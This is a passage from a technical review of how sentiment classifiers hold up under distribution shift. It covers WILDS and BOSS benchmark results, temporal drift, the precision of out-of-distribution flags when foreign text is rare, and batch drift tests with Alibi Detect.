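| Amazon, 2014 to 2018 | Amazon, 2000 to 2013 | 1.1 in the worst year |
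| Yelp, 2014 to 2019 | Yelp, 2006 to 2013 | 3.1 in the worst year |
| Amazon clothing, shoes and jewellery | Four other Amazon categories | 7.8 |
| Amazon pet supplies | Four other Amazon categories | 2.0 |

On most other product categories, the loss was smaller or absent. However, some of the comparison classifiers were trained on fewer reviews, which could hide a loss. Training on a wider range of products helped a little. When Koh and colleagues replaced a training set of book reviews with an equally large set from four categories, test accuracy rose in 20 of the 23 new categories, usually by one to three points.

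Koh and colleagues left these shifts out of the main benchmark because they included only datasets with a large drop in performance. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but a reader who knows only the benchmark may overestimate how much a typical shift lowers performance.

Time may matter more on social media. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) found that classifiers kept their accuracy over time fairly easily on Amazon book reviews, where the vocabulary is stable, but had more trouble on social media posts. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that tested how well systems perform over time. In one task, teams classified social media posts from different periods as positive or negative.

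*Keeping in Time* (Ninalga, 2023) describes the entry that came second of four, with an overall score of 0.6923. Ninalga put the date in front of each post so that the model could use it. He also used one model to label unlabeled posts, then trained a second model on them. The entry's score fell by 6.56% between posts from the training period and posts from soon after it, the smallest relative drop of any entry. A drop of that size would take a score of 0.75 to 0.70.

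Retraining on recent posts also helps, but it depends on a limited supply of new labels, as Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023) point out in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a later edition of the competition that covers only search systems.

More recent work on sentiment still uses archived collections. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) trains models on SST-2 and tests them on tweets, customer reviews, Yelp reviews and financial news. These sources vary widely, but researchers chose and labelled every text. Published studies that follow a sentiment classifier in live use seem rare or absent.

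Even archived collections can be cleaner than real traffic. For Amazon-WILDS, Koh and colleagues removed empty reviews, duplicates, reviews with HTML and reviews longer than 512 tokens, and kept only people with at least 150 reviews. The remaining reviewers are realistic but all prolific, and the data lacks the software faults included in the appliance test set. That test set, however, doesn't isolate new reviewers.

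Koh and colleagues measured accuracy, while Liang and colleagues measured uncertainty. A classifier could lose three points of accuracy on new reviewers with no change in its uncertainty.

### When foreign text is rare

Half the texts in the abstention test are foreign. A film site would probably receive far fewer, and that changes how far a user can trust a flag. Suppose a detector catches 95% of foreign texts and flags 5% of normal ones. If φ is the share of foreign texts, then

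precision = 0.95φ / (0.95φ + 0.05(1 − φ)).

| Share of foreign texts | Share of flagged texts that are foreign |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of 10,000 texts are foreign, the detector catches 95 of the 100 foreign texts and also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Someone who checks the flags by hand reads 590 texts to find those 95. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to lower its false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% and still catch 95% of the foreign texts.

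This can happen even when the AUROC is high. The detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of foreign and normal texts are both normally distributed with the same spread.

The ensemble that Liang and colleagues tested with a prior variance of 1 is similar to this invented detector. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.7% of correctly labelled film reviews. They also imply that it flagged between 95% and 99% of foreign texts, if it flagged no more mislabelled film reviews than correctly labelled ones. If 1% of the texts were foreign, only 13% to 23% of its flags would be on foreign texts. The lower figure applies if it also catches about a quarter of the mislabelled film reviews. Flags on those reviews are useful to someone who wants correct labels, but not to someone looking for text from the wrong source.

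The share of foreign text can also change suddenly. A retailer that starts selling appliances may go from almost no appliance reviews to thousands in a month, and a fault that sends whole records to the classifier could raise their share from zero to 100% within minutes. A threshold that suits the usual share would then be too strict.

### Choosing test sets by distance and difficulty

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that many shifted test sets are too similar to the training data or too easy. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment and four other language tasks, with one training dataset and three test sets from other sources for each task.

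For sentiment, they started with seven datasets. They chose Amazon reviews from 29 product categories for training because they wanted a large, varied set with a neutral class. IMDb was unsuitable because it has only two classes. They measured the similarity of two datasets by averaging each one's embeddings from SimCSE, a model that turns texts into embeddings, and taking the cosine similarity of the two averages. They also trained T5-large, a language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven datasets. Its accuracy on Amazon was 90.9%.

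| Test set | Kind of text | Classes | Similarity to Amazon (maximum 100) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 2 | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | Sentences chosen or written to be difficult | 3 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 3 | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

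Yuan and colleagues allowed at most one dataset from each source and preferred datasets with low similarity and a large loss of accuracy. They selected DynaSent, SemEval and SST.

They criticize the common practice of training on IMDb and testing on SST, or the reverse. Both datasets contain film reviews and have a similarity score of 84.6, which in their view makes the test close to an in-domain one. But the score misses differences that matter. The IMDb classifier that Arora and colleagues tested lost far more accuracy on SST-2 than on Yelp, even though IMDb's similarity to Yelp is just 39.9. IMDb reviews are about twelve times as long as SST sentences, and an average embedding may capture little of that difference.

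In the table, too, similarity predicts accuracy poorly. DynaSent is the second most similar to Amazon but has the lowest accuracy, and the rank correlation over the six test sets is only 0.37. Differences in the number of classes make the comparison harder to interpret, since SST includes neutral texts and IMDb does not. A classifier that is right on 92.7% of texts with a clear opinion and 40% of neutral ones would have an accuracy of 75.1% on a test set that is one-third neutral, which is almost exactly the SST result. Neutral sentences could therefore explain the whole gap between the two film datasets.

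*Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) gives evidence that label definitions have such an effect. Its classifiers did significantly worse when the classes were closer together in sentiment. They also tended to do better on longer texts, which would be another advantage for IMDb over SST.

Several findings from BOSS bear on how to prepare a classifier for new text:

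- Across sentiment models of different sizes and amounts of training, higher accuracy on Amazon went with higher accuracy on the foreign sets. But a gain of one point on Amazon brought less than one point elsewhere, so the gap widened as models improved.
- None of the five methods for making models more robust helped consistently. The best, FreeLB, changed accuracy by +0.6 points on DynaSent, −2.0 on SemEval and +1.5 on SST.
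- GPT-3.5-turbo, given only an instruction, was less accurate than the trained T5 on Amazon (85.6% against 90.9%). It was much more accurate on DynaSent (74.5% against 47.4%) and SemEval (68.3% against 49.9%), and slightly more accurate on SST.

Yuan and colleagues caution that the last comparison may overstate the performance of large language models, because their training data may have included the test texts. They write that the only confirmed shift for such models is a shift in time, which requires texts published after the training data end. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

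Direct criticism of BOSS is hard to find, and at least one later study, *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), kept its choice of sentiment datasets. Results in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) point to a weakness in choosing test sets by loss of accuracy. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, scored 60.8 on that dataset but 89.5 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, presumably because SQuAD's questions were easier. Similarly, a drop in accuracy may show that the new texts are harder for any model, including one trained on them. BOSS doesn't separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, whereas Koh and colleagues do by training a comparison classifier on the new source.

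Appliance reviews might not pass the BOSS selection. The Amazon classifier was 92.7% accurate on IMDb, which suggests that going from products to films, at least, isn't very hard for a good model. A company that sells appliances would still want to know how its film classifier performs on their reviews. A small drop in accuracy would be good news for the company, even though it would make the dataset less useful as a benchmark.

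### Testing a batch instead of a single text

Abstention requires a decision about each text. A company may also want to know whether this week's texts, taken together, differ from last month's. Seldon's *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews* shows how to test this with Alibi Detect, a software library for monitoring models.

The example compares a reference sample of 1,000 IMDb reviews, half of them negative, with new batches of 1,000. One batch has the same class balance, so the test should detect no shift. Two others are 10% and 90% negative. Further batches contain the reference reviews with 1% or 5% of their tokens replaced by a single word, such as "fantastic" or "horrible". Finally, the example tests a batch of Reuters news stories, using a different embedding.

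BERT turns each review into 768 numbers, and a small untrained network reduces these to 32. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares a batch of reference reviews with a batch of new ones on each of the 32 numbers. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. If 40% of the reference reviews and 52% of the new ones fall below some value, the gap is at least 0.12. An alternative test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all 32 numbers together. It shuffles the reviews between the batches 100 times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

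A batch test can detect a change that is too slight to see in any one text. Suppose one of the 32 numbers rises by 0.3 standard deviations in every new review. Using that number to pick out individual new reviews would give an AUROC of only 0.58. The gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions for that number would be about 0.12. With 1,000 reviews in each batch and the usual correction for 32 comparisons, a gap of about 0.085 triggers an alarm, so the test would usually detect the change.

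The batch test is poor at detecting rare foreign texts. If ten of the 1,000 new texts are filler strings, they can move a cumulative distribution by at most 0.01, however strange they are, so the test would almost always miss them. A good detector for single texts could catch most of the ten.

A change in class balance can trigger a batch test even when every review is an ordinary film review. The company may want this alert, because a different balance spoils calibration. But the balance could have changed just because a popular film came out, and the test doesn't identify the cause.

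The choice of embedding also affects what a batch test can detect. When Seldon repeats the example with embeddings from a small model trained only on IMDb, the test is less sensitive than with BERT embeddings. Seldon also notes that, strictly speaking, such a test checks the embeddings, not the text itself.

The average entropies from Liang and colleagues could be used as a simple batch test. The point estimate's average entropy is about 0.10 nats higher on appliance reviews than on film reviews. If single-text entropies have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over a batch of 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.005. An alarm set two standard errors above the film average would go off about half the time if 9% of the batch were appliance reviews. For raw review records, which have a higher average entropy, 4% would be enough.

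Such an alarm would not show whether the classifier's labels had become less accurate. To find out, the company could have people label a random sample from the new batch. With 200 labelled texts and an accuracy near 88%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 80% but too large to detect the loss of about three points that Koh and colleagues found for new reviewers.
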